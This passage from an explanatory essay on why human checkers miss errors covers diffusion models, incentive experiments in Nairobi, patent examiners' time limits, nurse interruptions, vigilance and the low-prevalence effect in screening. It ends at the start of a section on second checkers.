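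The model is also limited mainly to decisions that take less than a second, according to *Modeling Response Times for Two-Choice Decisions* (Ratcliff and Rouder, 1998), which adds that much longer decisions probably involve several attempts at deciding. The standard version assumes that evidence arrives at a constant rate over the second or two before the decision, according to *Diffusion Decision Model* (Ratcliff, Smith and colleagues, 2016). A lawyer reading an opinion for ten minutes does not meet that assumption, because something she learns on page four may change what she looks for on page five. The formulas are still useful for reasoning about checks, but they are not suited to predicting how many errors a lawyer will miss.

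### When looking longer brings no evidence

Suppose a checker lacks the knowledge to judge 10% of the items, so nothing he sees in them favours either verdict and the drift is zero. For zero drift, Srivastava and colleagues give an error rate of one half at every threshold and a mean time of *a*²/*s*². If the checker judges the other 90% with *v* = *s* = 1 as before, the results are as follows.

| Threshold | Wrong, items he can judge | Wrong, all items | Mean time, items he can judge | Mean time, items he cannot judge |
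|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.9% | 15.7% | 0.76 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.8% | 6.6% | 1.93 | 4 |
| 3 | 0.25% | 5.2% | 2.99 | 9 |

However high he sets the threshold, he does no better than chance on the 10% of items he cannot judge. He gets half of them wrong, so his overall error rate cannot fall below 5%. At the highest threshold in the table, he spends about a quarter of his time on these items.

A false belief is worse than ignorance. If the checker has learned the wrong rule, what he sees may favour the wrong verdict, which makes the drift negative. Looking longer then makes him more likely to be wrong. With a drift of −1, he is wrong 88% of the time at a threshold of 1 and 98% of the time at a threshold of 2. In James Reason's example, a physician applies the wrong formula to an antibiotic. He could work through it twice and get the same wrong dose.

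Psychologists have long allowed the drift to vary between items for a similar reason. Sun, Feuerriegel and Osth (2026), in *Can Systematic Drift Rate Variability Replace Random Variability in the Diffusion Decision Model?*, explain that with this variation the model predicts that accuracy will level off however high the threshold rises, and accuracy does level off in some memory experiments. Critics call the assumption ad hoc because it leaves the source of the variation unexplained. Sun and colleagues looked for its sources in word properties and in brain recordings from 132 people who took memory tests over 20 sessions. These measures accounted for a good deal of variation in drift but barely reduced the random part, and the researchers concluded that something else was also making errors slower than correct answers. The ceiling on accuracy is therefore better established than this explanation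 of it.

### A month's income for a right answer

Sims's theory predicts that people will make fewer errors when errors have worse consequences. But the extra effort is wasted if the drift is zero or negative. *Cognitive Biases* (Enke, Gneezy and colleagues, 2023) tested whether very large rewards improved reasoning among 1,236 college students at a laboratory in Nairobi.

Each student answered two questions for a flat payment, with no mention of a bonus. The experimenters then announced a bonus for correct answers to two questions of another type. The bonus, chosen at random for each session, was either 130 Kenyan shillings (about $1.30), a standard laboratory payment, or 13,000 shillings, a little more than the median student's monthly income. The laboratory strictly forbids deceiving participants, and about two-thirds of the students could later recall the exact amount.

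Enke and colleagues chose four well-known types of problem:

- The Cognitive Reflection Test has questions with a tempting wrong answer. A bat and a ball cost 110 shillings together and the bat costs 100 more than the ball, so the ball costs 5, but many people say 10.
- Base-rate problems ask, for example, how likely it is that a woman with a positive mammogram has cancer. The formula for the share of flags that are right, with a prevalence of 1%, a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90.4%, gives about 8%. Most people guess far higher.
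- The Wason task shows four cards and asks which ones a person must turn over to find out whether a rule such as "even numbers have green backs" is true. People tend to turn over the green card, which cannot disprove the rule, and forget the brown one, which can.
- In the anchoring task, students estimated quantities after first comparing them with an irrelevant number generated from their phone number and year of birth.

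The students tried harder for the large bonus, taking 39% longer on average than those offered the standard one. The increases ranged from 24% for anchoring to 52% for one version of the base-rate problem. Enke and colleagues found that the students' answers improved much less.

| Task | Mean time, standard bonus | Mean time, large bonus | Correct, standard bonus | Change with large bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
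| Cognitive Reflection Test | 157 s | 213 s | 38% | +9.9 points |
| Base rates, abstract | 303 s | 445 s | 11% | −2.7 points |
| Base rates, intuitive | 369 s | 560 s | 25% | +7.5 points |
| Wason cards, abstract | 175 s | 227 s | 19% | −4.8 points |
| Wason cards, intuitive | 106 s | 135 s | 59% | +2.8 points |

Only the gain on the Cognitive Reflection Test was statistically significant. In the anchoring task, the irrelevant number biased estimates about as strongly as before. Error rates under the large bonus still ranged from roughly 40% to 90%. The sample was large enough to rule out gains of more than 3 or 4 percentage points on the abstract problems, but gains of up to 18 points remain possible on some of the others.

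The flat-payment questions always came first, so order may have affected the comparison between a bonus and no bonus. The comparison between the two bonuses does not have this problem, because the experimenters assigned them at random.

Before publishing, Enke and colleagues told 45 researchers and 23 Harvard students how people performed without a bonus and asked them to predict the results with one. On average, they expected the standard bonus to improve performance by about 25% and the large one by another 25%. More than half of the predictions fell outside the 95% confidence interval around the true figure, and nine in ten of those were too high. Since professional researchers of incentives overestimated how much incentives would improve reasoning, judges and hospital managers may well do so too.

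Enke and colleagues think the result counts against theories in which people make these errors because accuracy is not worth the effort. The size of the bonus makes this a severe test. If people get a yes-or-no question wrong 40% of the time, *k*/*λ* in Sims's formula is about 0.4, and multiplying *k* by 100 would practically eliminate errors. Even if the larger bonus felt only ten times as valuable to the students, the error rate should fall below 2%. A defender of these theories could reply that the effort needed per unit of information is not constant for these problems, and that some students could not have reached the right answer with any amount of effort. But that amounts to saying that those students lacked the concept, which is how Enke and colleagues interpret the result.

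Two of their other findings are consistent with this. Within each group, an extra minute on a question was associated with only about one percentage point more correct answers. Students offered the large bonus were also about as confident as the others, so the extra time did not seem to make them more confident. The Cognitive Reflection Test may have been the exception because its tempting answer is easy to disprove. Anyone who adds 10 and 110 will see that the bat and ball would cost 120 shillings, and can then try again.

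### From puzzles to professional work

Errors on puzzles like these poorly represent the errors in professional work. Enke and colleagues chose the puzzles because people are known to get them systematically wrong, so the sample contains many mistakes and few slips. A pharmacist looking for a misplaced decimal point already knows what one looks like, so a reason to spend another half-minute might help him a good deal, as it might help a student who is about to add up the prices of the bat and ball.

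Professionals also have training and can look things up. Most of the students presumably did not know the formula for the mammogram problem and would have had to work it out. A radiologist could learn it in an afternoon and use it for the rest of her career. But she will also meet problems whose rules nobody has taught her, and with those she is closer to the students' position.

Another difference is that the students had up to 100 minutes for about an hour's work, and none of them used it all. The experiment therefore shows what happens when people who already have enough time decide to use more of it. But more time might help a checker who has to stop before he has finished reading, even if a bonus would not.

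The wording of the problem had a much larger effect than the money. Students gave correct answers 14% of the time when the Wason task used numbers and colours, and 57% of the time when it asked which drinkers in a bar to check for being under age. The same students answered both versions, and the logic is identical. A manager may therefore reduce errors more by changing how a form presents information than by raising the penalty for errors.

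### Patent examiners with half the time

Patent examiners are short of time. Before granting a patent, an examiner at the US Patent Office has to decide whether the invention is new and whether it would have been obvious to someone skilled in the field. She searches earlier patents and publications, known as prior art, compares them with the application, writes up any objections and answers the applicant's replies. She spends an average of 19 hours on each application, spread over several years.

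Frakes and Wasserman (2017), in *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?*, used the fact that the office gives examiners less time for the same work as they rise through the pay grades. Each promotion cuts the time by about 10% to 15%. In artificial intelligence, one of the most complex fields, an examiner at grade 7 has 45.1 hours per application and one at grade 14 has 23.4. For compound tools, one of the simplest, the allowance falls from 19.7 hours to 10.2.

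Frakes and Wasserman collected about 1.4 million applications that the office had finished with by July 2012. Some 9,000 examiners handled them and granted 68%. As an individual examiner rose from grade 7 to grade 14, and her time per application fell by about half, her grant rate rose by 10 to 19 percentage points. The 19-point estimate adjusts for changes from year to year across the office, and the 10-point estimate also adjusts for the examiner's years of experience.

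Frakes and Wasserman follow the same examiners through their careers instead of comparing senior examiners with junior ones. Such a comparison would be misleading because those who win promotion may always have been readier to grant patents, and the office may have hired different kinds of people in different decades. Supervisors assign applications within each technical group more or less at random, so a promoted examiner does not start receiving better inventions. To check this, Frakes and Wasserman looked at whether applications came from larger companies or had previously been filed abroad, and found little change after promotion.

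Promotion also changes other things, such as pay and seniority. But pay rises within a grade, which do not affect examiners' hours, do not raise grant rates. The grant rate jumps at each promotion and then tends to fall in the following years. Among examiners who stay at grade 14, it falls by more than 5 points by the ninth year. Neither higher pay nor growing laziness explains this pattern well.

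Lighter supervision is harder to rule out as an explanation. Examiners gain authority to sign off their own work at the top two promotions, and supervisors may informally relax their oversight before then. Frakes and Wasserman acknowledge that some of the rise in grant rates could come from examiners shirking when unsupervised. They think time is the better explanation because grant rates also rise at the earlier promotions, where the formal level of supervision stays the same. Obviousness objections decline the most, and they take the longest to establish because the examiner has to piece them together from several documents. Examiners also contribute a slightly smaller share of the prior art cited in the patents they grant.

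A higher grant rate is a problem only if the additional patents are bad. Frakes and Wasserman had no independent record of which patents were valid, so they looked at inventions whose owners had also applied in Europe and Japan, where the offices apply similar standards but spend more on each application. US patents granted at grade 14 were 7 percentage points less likely to succeed at both foreign offices than those granted at grade 7. This is a rough measure, since the foreign offices make errors too, but it suggests the busier examiners were granting patents for weaker inventions.

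Frakes and Wasserman estimate that the patent office would grant about 40,000 to 45,000 fewer patents a year if every examiner had as many hours as those at grade 7.

### Why missing time becomes approval

When patent examiners are short of time, their errors tend toward granting patents on bad inventions rather than rejecting good ones. American law presumes that an application deserves a patent, so an examiner must grant it unless she can find and explain a reason to reject it. If her time runs out before she finds the document that would defeat the application, the applicant gets the patent.

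She also has practical reasons to follow the rule. Frakes and Wasserman point out that a notice of allowance needs almost no justification, while even a vague rejection takes time to write. A weak rejection also gives the applicant grounds to argue, which takes more of her time later.

In terms of the drift-diffusion model, she faces a deadline, and the law determines what happens to applications that have not reached either threshold by then. Many other checks have the same default. A reviewer who finds nothing wrong with a brief or a piece of code normally lets it through, so haste will produce more misses than false alarms. The coin toss in the zero-drift example therefore overstates how many errors the checker catches. If he cannot recognise a type of error and passes whatever he finds no fault with, he will miss every error of that type. Where the burden of proof is reversed, as when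 a drug company has to convince a regulator that a medicine works, a shortage of time should instead lead to delays and refusals.

How much a lost hour matters also depends on how easily the examiner can find the evidence. *Investing in Ex Ante Regulation*, a working paper by Frakes and Wasserman (2020), separates two kinds of drug patent. Primary patents cover the active ingredient, which is easier to search for because its chemical structure defines it precisely. Secondary patents cover features such as the dose or capsule form, and examiners need to make finer judgements about whether those are obvious. Soon after an examiner's promotion, the share of their secondary patents that the European office also allowed fell by about 10 percentage points. Promotion had no detectable effect on the share for primary patents.

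The effect on secondary patents was weaker where the American examiner could have seen the European office's search report, which would have spared her some searching. In 2010 the U.S. Patent Office gave all examiners two more hours per application, and the quality of secondary drug patents then improved by the same measures. This supports the view that time matters, because examiners got the extra hours without a promotion or a change in supervision.

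### Which errors effort removes

More time helped the patent examiners but not the students in Nairobi. An examiner with ten more hours can search more databases and find a document she had not seen. A student who did not know how to combine a base rate with a test result already had all the numbers, so he spent the extra minutes looking at them again.

More effort therefore removes errors that the checker knows how to find but has not yet looked for. These include invented quotations, undiscovered prior art and most slips. More effort does little about errors he would not recognise if he saw them. To correct those, someone has to teach him the rule, show him the missing fact or present the problem in a form he can reason about.

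Larger court fines for invented citations have a reasonable chance of getting lawyers to look up their cases if they have the time. They should do less to prevent mistakes by lawyers who read a real opinion and misunderstand it. Fines also don't add hours to the day, so a lawyer with a fixed working day who spends longer on citations has to spend less time on other work, where errors may then increase.

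Checkers may learn with experience to catch errors that more time alone would not have helped them catch. Frakes and Wasserman suggest that grant rates fall in the years after a promotion because examiners gradually get better at building rejections in the time they have. An experienced examiner may need only 20 hours to fault an application that a new one could not have faulted in 40. Practice is also a form of effort, but it takes years, so it cannot help with the item being checked now.

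To find out which kind of error it has, an organisation can give checkers some items containing errors they previously missed, mixed with correct items, and let them take as long as they like. It can attribute the errors they now find to a lack of time or attention, and expect more of either to help. The errors they miss again will need a different remedy.

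## Cognitive load, interruption and the search for rare errors

Most checkers have limited time for each item. A pharmacist has to keep several facts in mind while she checks a dose, a colleague may interrupt her halfway through, and she has probably found nothing wrong in the last hundred prescriptions. Any of these can make her miss an error she knows how to find. Psychologists have mostly studied memory, interruption and rarity in separate experiments, and the evidence is strongest for rarity.

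### How much a checker can keep in mind

Working memory is the small store in which people keep information while they use it. Estimates of its size range from about four to seven items. Cognitive load is the demand a task places on this store at a given moment.

John Sweller, an Australian educational psychologist, built a theory of teaching on this limit in the 1980s. As *What does germane load mean?* explains, the theory assumes that people store knowledge in long-term memory as schemas, which combine many facts into one item and so take up little working memory. For example, a student reads a drug name, a number, a unit and a frequency as four separate items, while an experienced pharmacist recognizes them together as a normal adult dose.

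Sweller distinguished three kinds of cognitive load. Intrinsic load comes from the material itself and depends on how many elements a person has to consider together. A list of chemical symbols has low intrinsic load because a student can learn each symbol separately. Extraneous load comes from poor presentation, such as irrelevant details mixed in with relevant ones. Germane load is the effort of building new schemas.

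The theory is about learning, but the first two kinds of load also apply to checking. To catch the unadjusted antibiotic in Reason's example, the pharmacist has to consider the drug, the dose and a blood test of the patient's kidney function together, which creates intrinsic load. If she has to remember the dose while she looks for the test result on another screen, that adds extraneous load, which the hospital could remove by showing the dose and the result together.

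These loads have proved hard to measure. The theory originally treated load as a single quantity, and *The Validation and Further Development of the Multidimensional Cognitive Load Scale* notes that researchers still disagree about how to divide it. *The evolution of cognitive load theory and its application to medical education* criticises earlier questionnaires for using a single question to measure one or more types of load. Klepsch, Schmitz and Seufert (2017), in *Development and Validation of Two Instruments*, wrote that no instrument yet measured the three types separately. In one of their own methods, they taught learners the difference between the types, then asked them to rate 24 learning situations.

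Without an independent measure of load, a supporter of the theory can explain almost any result by calling the load extraneous when people did badly and germane when they did well. Support that helps beginners may also do nothing for experts or even hinder them, which researchers call the expertise reversal effect. For example, a prompt that reminds a student what to look for only gives a specialist more to read.

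Experimenters can avoid some of these problems by adding a known load. In a study published in 2006, the psychologist Wim De Neys had people judge whether arguments were logically valid while remembering a pattern of dots. A harder pattern led to more errors when logic and common belief conflicted, but made little difference when they agreed. In later experiments, De Neys and others found that many people who reason correctly can still do so with a memory load and a tight deadline. Extra load seems to do more harm when a person has to work out the answer than when it comes automatically. If this holds for pharmacists, a preoccupied pharmacist should still notice a tenfold overdose but be more likely to overlook the antibiotic.

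### Interrupted nurses

An interruption adds to cognitive load because the person has to remember where they left off. Johanna Westbrook, an Australian health researcher, led the best-known study of this in hospitals. *Association of interruptions with an increased risk* (2010) reports that observers spent 505 hours watching 98 nurses prepare and give 4,271 drugs to 720 patients on six wards of two Sydney hospitals. The observers recorded interruptions and procedural failures, such as poor aseptic technique. The researchers then compared these observations with the patients' charts to find clinical errors, such as a wrong dose.

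Nurses were interrupted during 53% of drug administrations. Each interruption was associated with 12.7% more clinical errors and 12.1% more procedural failures. The estimated risk of a major error was 2.3% without interruptions and 4.7% with four. More experienced nurses were no less likely to make clinical errors.

The unadjusted figures are less consistent. The last row of this table is what remains after subtracting the first two from the study's totals.

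| Interruptions | Drugs given | With a clinical error | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2,005 | 507 | 25.3% |
| Three | 175 | 68 | 38.9% |
| Any other number | 2,091 | 492 | 23.5% |

Most of the drugs in the last row presumably involved one or two interruptions, and nurses made errors with them slightly less often than when nobody interrupted. The table does not contradict the 12.7% figure, which comes from a statistical model, but that figure is an average and may hide how little harm one interruption does. The nurses who had three interruptions may also have been on busier wards or looking after sicker patients, which could cause errors in other ways. A Macquarie University summary of the study calls interruptions "clearly only one contributor". Nurses made errors with a quarter of the drugs they gave without interruption, so a ward without interruptions would still have many errors.

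Westbrook, Raban and colleagues (2018) later shadowed 36 emergency doctors for 120 hours in *Task errors by emergency physicians are associated with interruptions, multitasking, fatigue*, tested their working memory and asked how much they had slept. Interruptions, multitasking and fatigue were all associated with errors, and doctors with more working memory capacity made fewer. However, Westbrook's slides in *Analysing what goes wrong*, from the Australasian College for Emergency Medicine (ACEM), report that the association between multitasking and clinical errors in prescriptions was not statistically significant.

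Stronger evidence that interruptions cause errors comes from a simulated chemotherapy clinic, where experimenters could decide when to interrupt. In *Mitigating errors caused by interruptions during medication verification and administration*, significantly more nurses made errors when interrupted. The researchers then redesigned the procedures with help from staff. Before the redesign, 16 of 18 interrupted nurses made an error in verifying the volume of drug in a syringe, compared with 11 of 19 afterwards. The number who made an error in programming the volume into a pump fell from 17 of 18 to 11 of 19. The improvement is useful, but the groups were small and more than half of the nurses still made each error.

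Hospitals have also tried to stop interruptions by giving nurses "do not interrupt" vests. Westbrook tested a package of measures that included a vest in a trial of eight wards in Adelaide, with four chosen at random to receive the package. Nurses on those wards had significantly fewer interruptions unrelated to medication, but Patient Safety Learning's *Effectiveness of a ‘do not interrupt’ bundled intervention to reduce interruptions* questions whether the reduction was large enough to affect errors much.

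*Effectiveness of a ‘do not interrupt’ vest intervention to reduce medication errors* describes another trial, which also measured errors. Interruptions affected 15.0% of observed opportunities for error with vests and 20.8% without, but the difference was not significant, and the vest group already had fewer interruptions before the trial. Nurses with vests made errors on 188 of 2,653 opportunities (7.1%), and those without on 210 of 3,373 (6.2%). The vests may have failed to reduce errors because people kept interrupting, so the trial is a poor test of whether fewer interruptions would help. Westbrook's slides suggest limiting unnecessary interruptions and giving staff cues that help them find their place again.

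### Tiredness and ego depletion

Two large projects have found little evidence for ego depletion, the scientific version of the common idea that a checker's willpower runs out during the day. The theory holds that self-control draws on a limited supply, so one demanding task leaves less for the next. Many small experiments supported it after 1998, but in 2016, 23 laboratories ran the same experiment on more than 2,000 people and found an effect close to zero. A second project with 36 laboratories and about 3,500 people, published in 2021, also found very little effect.

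Despite these failures, tired people may still work less well than rested ones. Losing a night's sleep is different from making many decisions, and the emergency doctors' errors were associated with fatigue. But the number of decisions a checker has made today is weak evidence that her judgement has declined. A manager who wants to limit shifts for that reason should measure how many known errors staff catch in each hour of the shift.

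### Estimating the chance of an error

Safety engineers need estimates of human error even when psychologists disagree about its causes. One popular method is HEART, the Human Error Assessment and Reduction Technique, which the British engineer Jeremy Williams developed in the mid-1980s. *Nurse-Task Matching Decision Support System Based on FSPC-HEART Method* describes nine generic types of task and 38 conditions that make errors more likely. The analyst picks the type that best fits the task and takes its nominal error rate *G* from a table. For each condition present, the analyst then looks up a multiplier *M* and estimates a share *A* between 0 and 1, which represents how far the condition applies. The formula is

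error probability = *G* × ∏[(*M* − 1) × *A* + 1],

where ∏ means multiplying the brackets for all the conditions together.

In Williams's tables, a routine, highly practised and rapid task has a nominal error rate of 0.02, and a shortage of time to detect and correct errors can multiply that rate by up to 11. If an analyst judges that 0.4 of the time shortage's full effect applies, the multiplier becomes (11 − 1) × 0.4 + 1 = 5. The estimated error probability is then 0.02 × 5 = 0.10, or one error in 10 attempts instead of one in 50.

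The error probability depends heavily on the share the analyst chooses. A share of 0.1 gives 0.04, and a share of 1 gives 0.22. The formula also multiplies the conditions as if each did the same proportional harm regardless of the others, but an interruption may do much more harm to somebody who is already short of time. Accounts differ on where the numbers came from. *Flight safety assessment based on an integrated human reliability quantification approach* says that Williams derived them statistically from fields such as nuclear power and shipping, while the nursing paper says that experts set them.

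The main validation compared estimates from HEART and two similar methods with known error rates. *Estimating the impact of label design* reports that the estimates correlated significantly with the true values. Precision, meaning the share of estimates within a factor of ten of the true value, ranged from 60% to 87% and averaged 72%. By this generous standard, an estimate of 0.10 would count as precise whether the true error rate was 0.01 or 1. HEART can therefore help an engineer decide which of several tasks to redesign first, but it is much too rough to show whether a person makes more errors than a machine when their rates differ by a factor of two or three.

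### Watching a clock for two hours

During the Second World War, airborne radar operators in the British air force kept missing German submarines. In 1943, the psychologist Norman Mackworth began investigating why. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues, 2025) describes the test he designed to imitate the operators' work. People watched a clock hand move in regular steps against a blank background and reported the occasional double jump. Their detection rate dropped steeply in the first half-hour of a two-hour watch and more slowly after that.

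People detect fewer infrequent signals as a long watch goes on, an effect psychologists call the vigilance decrement. It typically appears within 20 to 35 minutes, with half of the decline in the first 15, according to *Generalized Deep Learning EEG Models for Cross-Participant and Cross-Task Detection*. It comes sooner in harder tasks and is larger when signals are brief.

The cause is still in dispute after more than 75 years of research, as Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek (2026) point out in *Advances in vigilance research*. *An examination of sustained attention during complex multitasking scenarios* describes one family of theories in which watching is demanding and uses up mental resources. Rival theories hold that watching demands too little, so the mind wanders.

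Researchers also disagree about what gets worse. A person who reports fewer double jumps may have become worse at seeing them, more reluctant to report them, or more likely to have brief lapses of attention. *Beyond detection rate* criticizes the detection rate because it cannot distinguish these explanations. Hemmerich and colleagues cite one study that found all three changes, and later studies that found good evidence only for reluctance and lapses of attention.

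Mackworth's results may not fully apply to other checks, because his signals vanished if the watcher looked away. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* notes that a screening image, such as a mammogram, stays in view until the checker moves on, and the same is true of a contract. A brief lapse should do less harm when the checker can look again. But a growing reluctance to report anything could affect someone checking a contract as easily as someone watching Mackworth's clock.

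### Why a good checker misses rare errors

Signal detection theory describes this reluctance mathematically. Suppose we represent how suspicious each item seems to the checker by a number *x*. This number varies around 0 for correct items and around a higher value, *d*′ (pronounced "d-prime"), for faulty ones, with a standard deviation of 1 in both cases. The larger *d*′ is, the better the checker can tell faulty items from correct ones. The checker flags an item when *x* is above a chosen level *k*, called the criterion.

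Psychologists often call *d*′ "sensitivity", but it is different from sensitivity as the share of errors caught. That share depends on both *d*′ and *k*. The miss rate is

Φ(*k* − *d*′),

where Φ(*z*) is the probability that a normally distributed number with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 falls below *z*. The false alarm rate is 1 − Φ(*k*).

To find the best criterion, consider an item that gives the impression *x*. An impression of that strength is exp(*d*′*x* − *d*′²/2) times as likely from a faulty item as from a correct one. Before looking, the odds that the item is faulty are *p*/(1 − *p*), where *p* is the prevalence. If a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, the checker should flag the item when the product of these two numbers is more than 1. Solving for *x* gives

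*k* = *d*′/2 + (1/*d*′) ln[(1 − *p*)/*p*].

For a checker with a *d*′ of 2, the results are as follows.

| Prevalence | Best criterion | Errors missed | Correct items flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.00 | 16% | 16% |
| 10% | 2.10 | 54% | 1.8% |
| 1% | 3.30 | 90% | 0.05% |

An ideal observer, who makes the best possible use of these impressions, thus misses 16% of the errors at 50% prevalence and about 90% at 1%, although *d*′ is the same. In 10,000 items at 1% prevalence, she misses about 90 of the 100 errors and flags about five correct items. If she kept the criterion of 1, she would miss only 16 errors but flag about 1,570 correct items. If misses and false alarms are equally bad, it is therefore better to miss most of the errors than to flag so many correct items.

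People miss a larger share of targets when the targets are rare, which is known as the low-prevalence effect. In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had people look for targets in artificial displays that resembled baggage. When the experimenters reduced the prevalence of targets from 50% to 1%, the miss rate rose from 7% to 30%, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. In another version with several kinds of target, people missed 11% of the common kind, 25% of a rarer kind and 52% of the rarest.

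Participants shifted less than an ideal observer would. If misses and false alarms were equally common at 50% prevalence, a miss rate of 7% would correspond to a *d*′ of about 3, and an ideal observer with that *d*′ would miss about 53% of targets at 1% prevalence. Participants missed 30%. This comparison is rough because they raised very few false alarms. They may have shifted less because they thought a miss was worse than a false alarm, or because they didn't fully adjust to how rare the targets were.

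*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. People's criterion was 1.8 standard deviations higher at low prevalence, with no reliable change in *d*′. The size of the shift is less certain than its direction because fewer than half of the eligible comparisons had enough data to include. Smaller studies also tended to report larger effects, which suggests that some weak results went unpublished.

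A higher criterion only partly explains why people miss rare targets. They also stop searching sooner when targets are rare. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reports that they look directly at fewer objects, so they can miss a weapon by never looking at it. Caruso and colleagues describe a model with two thresholds, one for deciding that an object is a target and one for giving up the search.

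Fleck and Mitroff (2007) offer a less worrying explanation. In their experiments, many of the misses were hasty responses. People had seen the target but were so used to pressing the "no" key that they pressed it again. They caught many of these errors when they could correct their last answer. In later experiments with harder searches, misses remained common even when people had to slow down and could correct themselves. An undo button may therefore help someone who clicks "approve" hundreds of times a day to reverse a hasty click, but it will not help her catch a problem she did not see.

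### Mammograms and baggage

Radiologists who screen for breast cancer find three or four cancers per thousand women. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) tested whether this rarity affects radiologists at work. Over nine months, they slipped 100 old mammograms, half of them showing cancer, into the normal workflow of a hospital where 14 radiologists took part. This raised the prevalence of cancer from about 0.3% to about 1%. Nine months later, six of the radiologists read all 100 mammograms in a laboratory session of about three hours, where the prevalence was 50%.

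The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic and 12% of the same cancers in the laboratory. All six laboratory readers found the same seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic, and at least one reader found each of the other eight. The radiologists flagged 20% of the healthy mammograms in the clinic and 27% in the laboratory, a difference that could be due to chance.

The two settings differed in more than prevalence. A false alarm in the laboratory did not send anyone for further tests, which may have made the radiologists more willing to flag a doubtful image. Evans and colleagues think motivation is an unlikely explanation, since people should, if anything, try harder when they believe the patient is real. They also explain that a cleaner experiment is impossible because radiologists would notice at once if half of their patients had cancer, and in a laboratory study at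 1% prevalence they would have to read thousands of healthy mammograms.

A shift in criterion alone does not quite explain the results either. Under the signal detection model, if the radiologists had kept their laboratory *d*′ and raised their criterion until they missed 30% of cancers, they would have flagged only about 10% of the healthy mammograms instead of 20%. They may also have been somewhat worse at telling cancer from healthy tissue in the clinic, perhaps because of interruptions or workload. But there were only 50 healthy mammograms, so the difference is only about five mammograms.

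*Why we still miss breast cancers* reports that nearly half of the cancers radiologists miss are visible in retrospect. But a reviewer who knows where the cancer later appeared has an advantage, and Evans and colleagues note that estimates of missed cancers depend on whether the reviewer knew.

Airport screeners also show the prevalence effect. *Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners* (Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues, 2013) found it in people who had just completed their training, and Caruso and colleagues found no reliable difference between professionals and novices across all their studies. Experience may make screeners better at recognising weapons, but it also teaches them that almost no bags contain one.

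Some weapons are much rarer than the targets in a normal experiment. Mitroff and Biggs, in *The ultra-rare-item effect*, used data from millions of searches in Airport Scanner, a smartphone game, and found that players were very poor at detecting the rarest items. Players have less reason to be careful than airport staff, but only a game could supply enough searches to measure such rare events. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites a miss rate of up to 95% among real baggage screeners, but there is no comparison rate for when targets are common, so we cannot tell how many of the misses were due to rarity.

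### Breaks and rewards

Breaks can counter the vigilance decrement, but they should do little about the low-prevalence effect because they do not make errors any more common. Mackworth found that alternating half-hour watches with half-hour rests prevented the fall in detection, and most of the decline he measured came within one such watch. Evans and colleagues found that radiologists missed fewer cancers in a three-hour session than in the clinic, which also suggests that time spent reading was not the main problem.

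Rewards can change the criterion. If a miss costs *R* times as much as a false alarm, the best criterion becomes

*k* = *d*′/2 + (1/*d*′) ln[(1 − *p*)/(*pR*)].

At 1% prevalence and a *d*′ of 2, an ideal observer misses 90% of errors when *R* is 1, 56% when it is 10 and 16% when it is 99. She misses fewer only because she flags more items, so her false alarm rate rises from 0.05% to 16%. The large bonuses in Nairobi did little for students who lacked the right method, but a checker can flag more items without any new knowledge.

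People respond to rewards less than this formula predicts. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, larger rewards for rare targets improved their detection, but prevalence still had more influence than reward. An employer also needs the resources to handle the extra flags. Managers who praise staff for catching errors but complain about every false alarm push the criterion in opposite directions.

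### Feedback and planted errors

Telling checkers after every item whether they were right can make the low-prevalence effect worse. Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift of criterion in experiments that gave this feedback. When targets are rare, nearly all feedback confirms that there was nothing to find, so people learn to expect nothing. In some tasks, including spotting road hazards and matching faces, the effect appeared only with feedback. Most professionals rarely learn the outcome of each decision immediately, so laboratory experiments with constant feedback may exaggerate how much professionals miss.

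Feedback that emphasises misses makes people more willing to flag items. Caruso and colleagues describe an experiment that told people they had missed targets when there had been none. The participants then flagged more items and caught more of the real targets. In a simulated mammography task, exaggerated feedback about misses made people flag too readily. An employer could not reasonably give radiologists false feedback, but it could tell them promptly about cancers they did miss.

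Another way to change expectations is to plant known errors among the real work. Airport X-ray machines do this by inserting fictional images of weapons into pictures of real bags. The table for the ideal observer gives an idea of the effect. Suppose a company adds 1,000 faulty documents to 10,000 real ones, of which 100 are faulty. This raises the prevalence of faulty documents from 1% to 10%. An ideal observer who cannot tell the planted documents from the others would then miss 54 of the 100 real errors instead of 90. She would also flag about 177 correct documents instead of five and have 10% more to read.

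*Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven changes that Wolfe and colleagues tried to help people find rare targets, including slower responses and two people searching together. Only one helped, which was to insert short bursts of frequent targets, with feedback, into long periods of rare targets without feedback. It also increased false alarms. Hopkin's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect* reports that the airport screeners found more of the banned objects during a similar burst in the fourth of five sets of bags, and that the improvement lasted into the fifth, when the objects were rare again. One further set of bags is too short a follow-up to show how often a manager would need to repeat the burst.

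More recently, *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* found that planted targets can reduce the effect. They help less with misses by people who stop searching at different points each time. *Errors in visual search* found that misses of clearly visible targets were almost entirely random, and concluded that such errors may be hard to reduce without more time and attention. People were more likely to repeatedly miss targets that were hard to see, and drawing attention to those targets helped somewhat.

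Planted errors also let an organisation measure how well its checking works, because it knows how many errors it planted and can count how many its staff caught. Evans and colleagues suggested using their method this way in routine audits. The result applies only to errors like the planted ones, and staff may learn to recognise those. Planted cases also take time to read, which a hospital could instead use to have a second radiologist read the same mammograms as the first. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* compared the two approaches and found that planted cases did not improve sensitivity over double screening.

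## What a second person adds

Suppose a checker misses 10% of errors and a second checker independently misses 10% of those the first let through. Together they miss 1%, and a third checker of the same quality would reduce that to 0.1%. This arithmetic makes it attractive to have a second nurse check a dose or a second radiologist read a mammogram. The arithmetic holds only if the second checker is as good at catching the errors the first one missed as at catching any others.

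A second checker also raises false alarms. In the earlier example of 1,000 documents, the first checker passed 935, of which four contained errors. An independent second checker with the same sensitivity (80%) and specificity (95%) would catch about three of those four but would also flag about 47 correct documents. One in 16 of her flags would be right, compared with one in four of the first checker's.

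### When one miss makes another more likely

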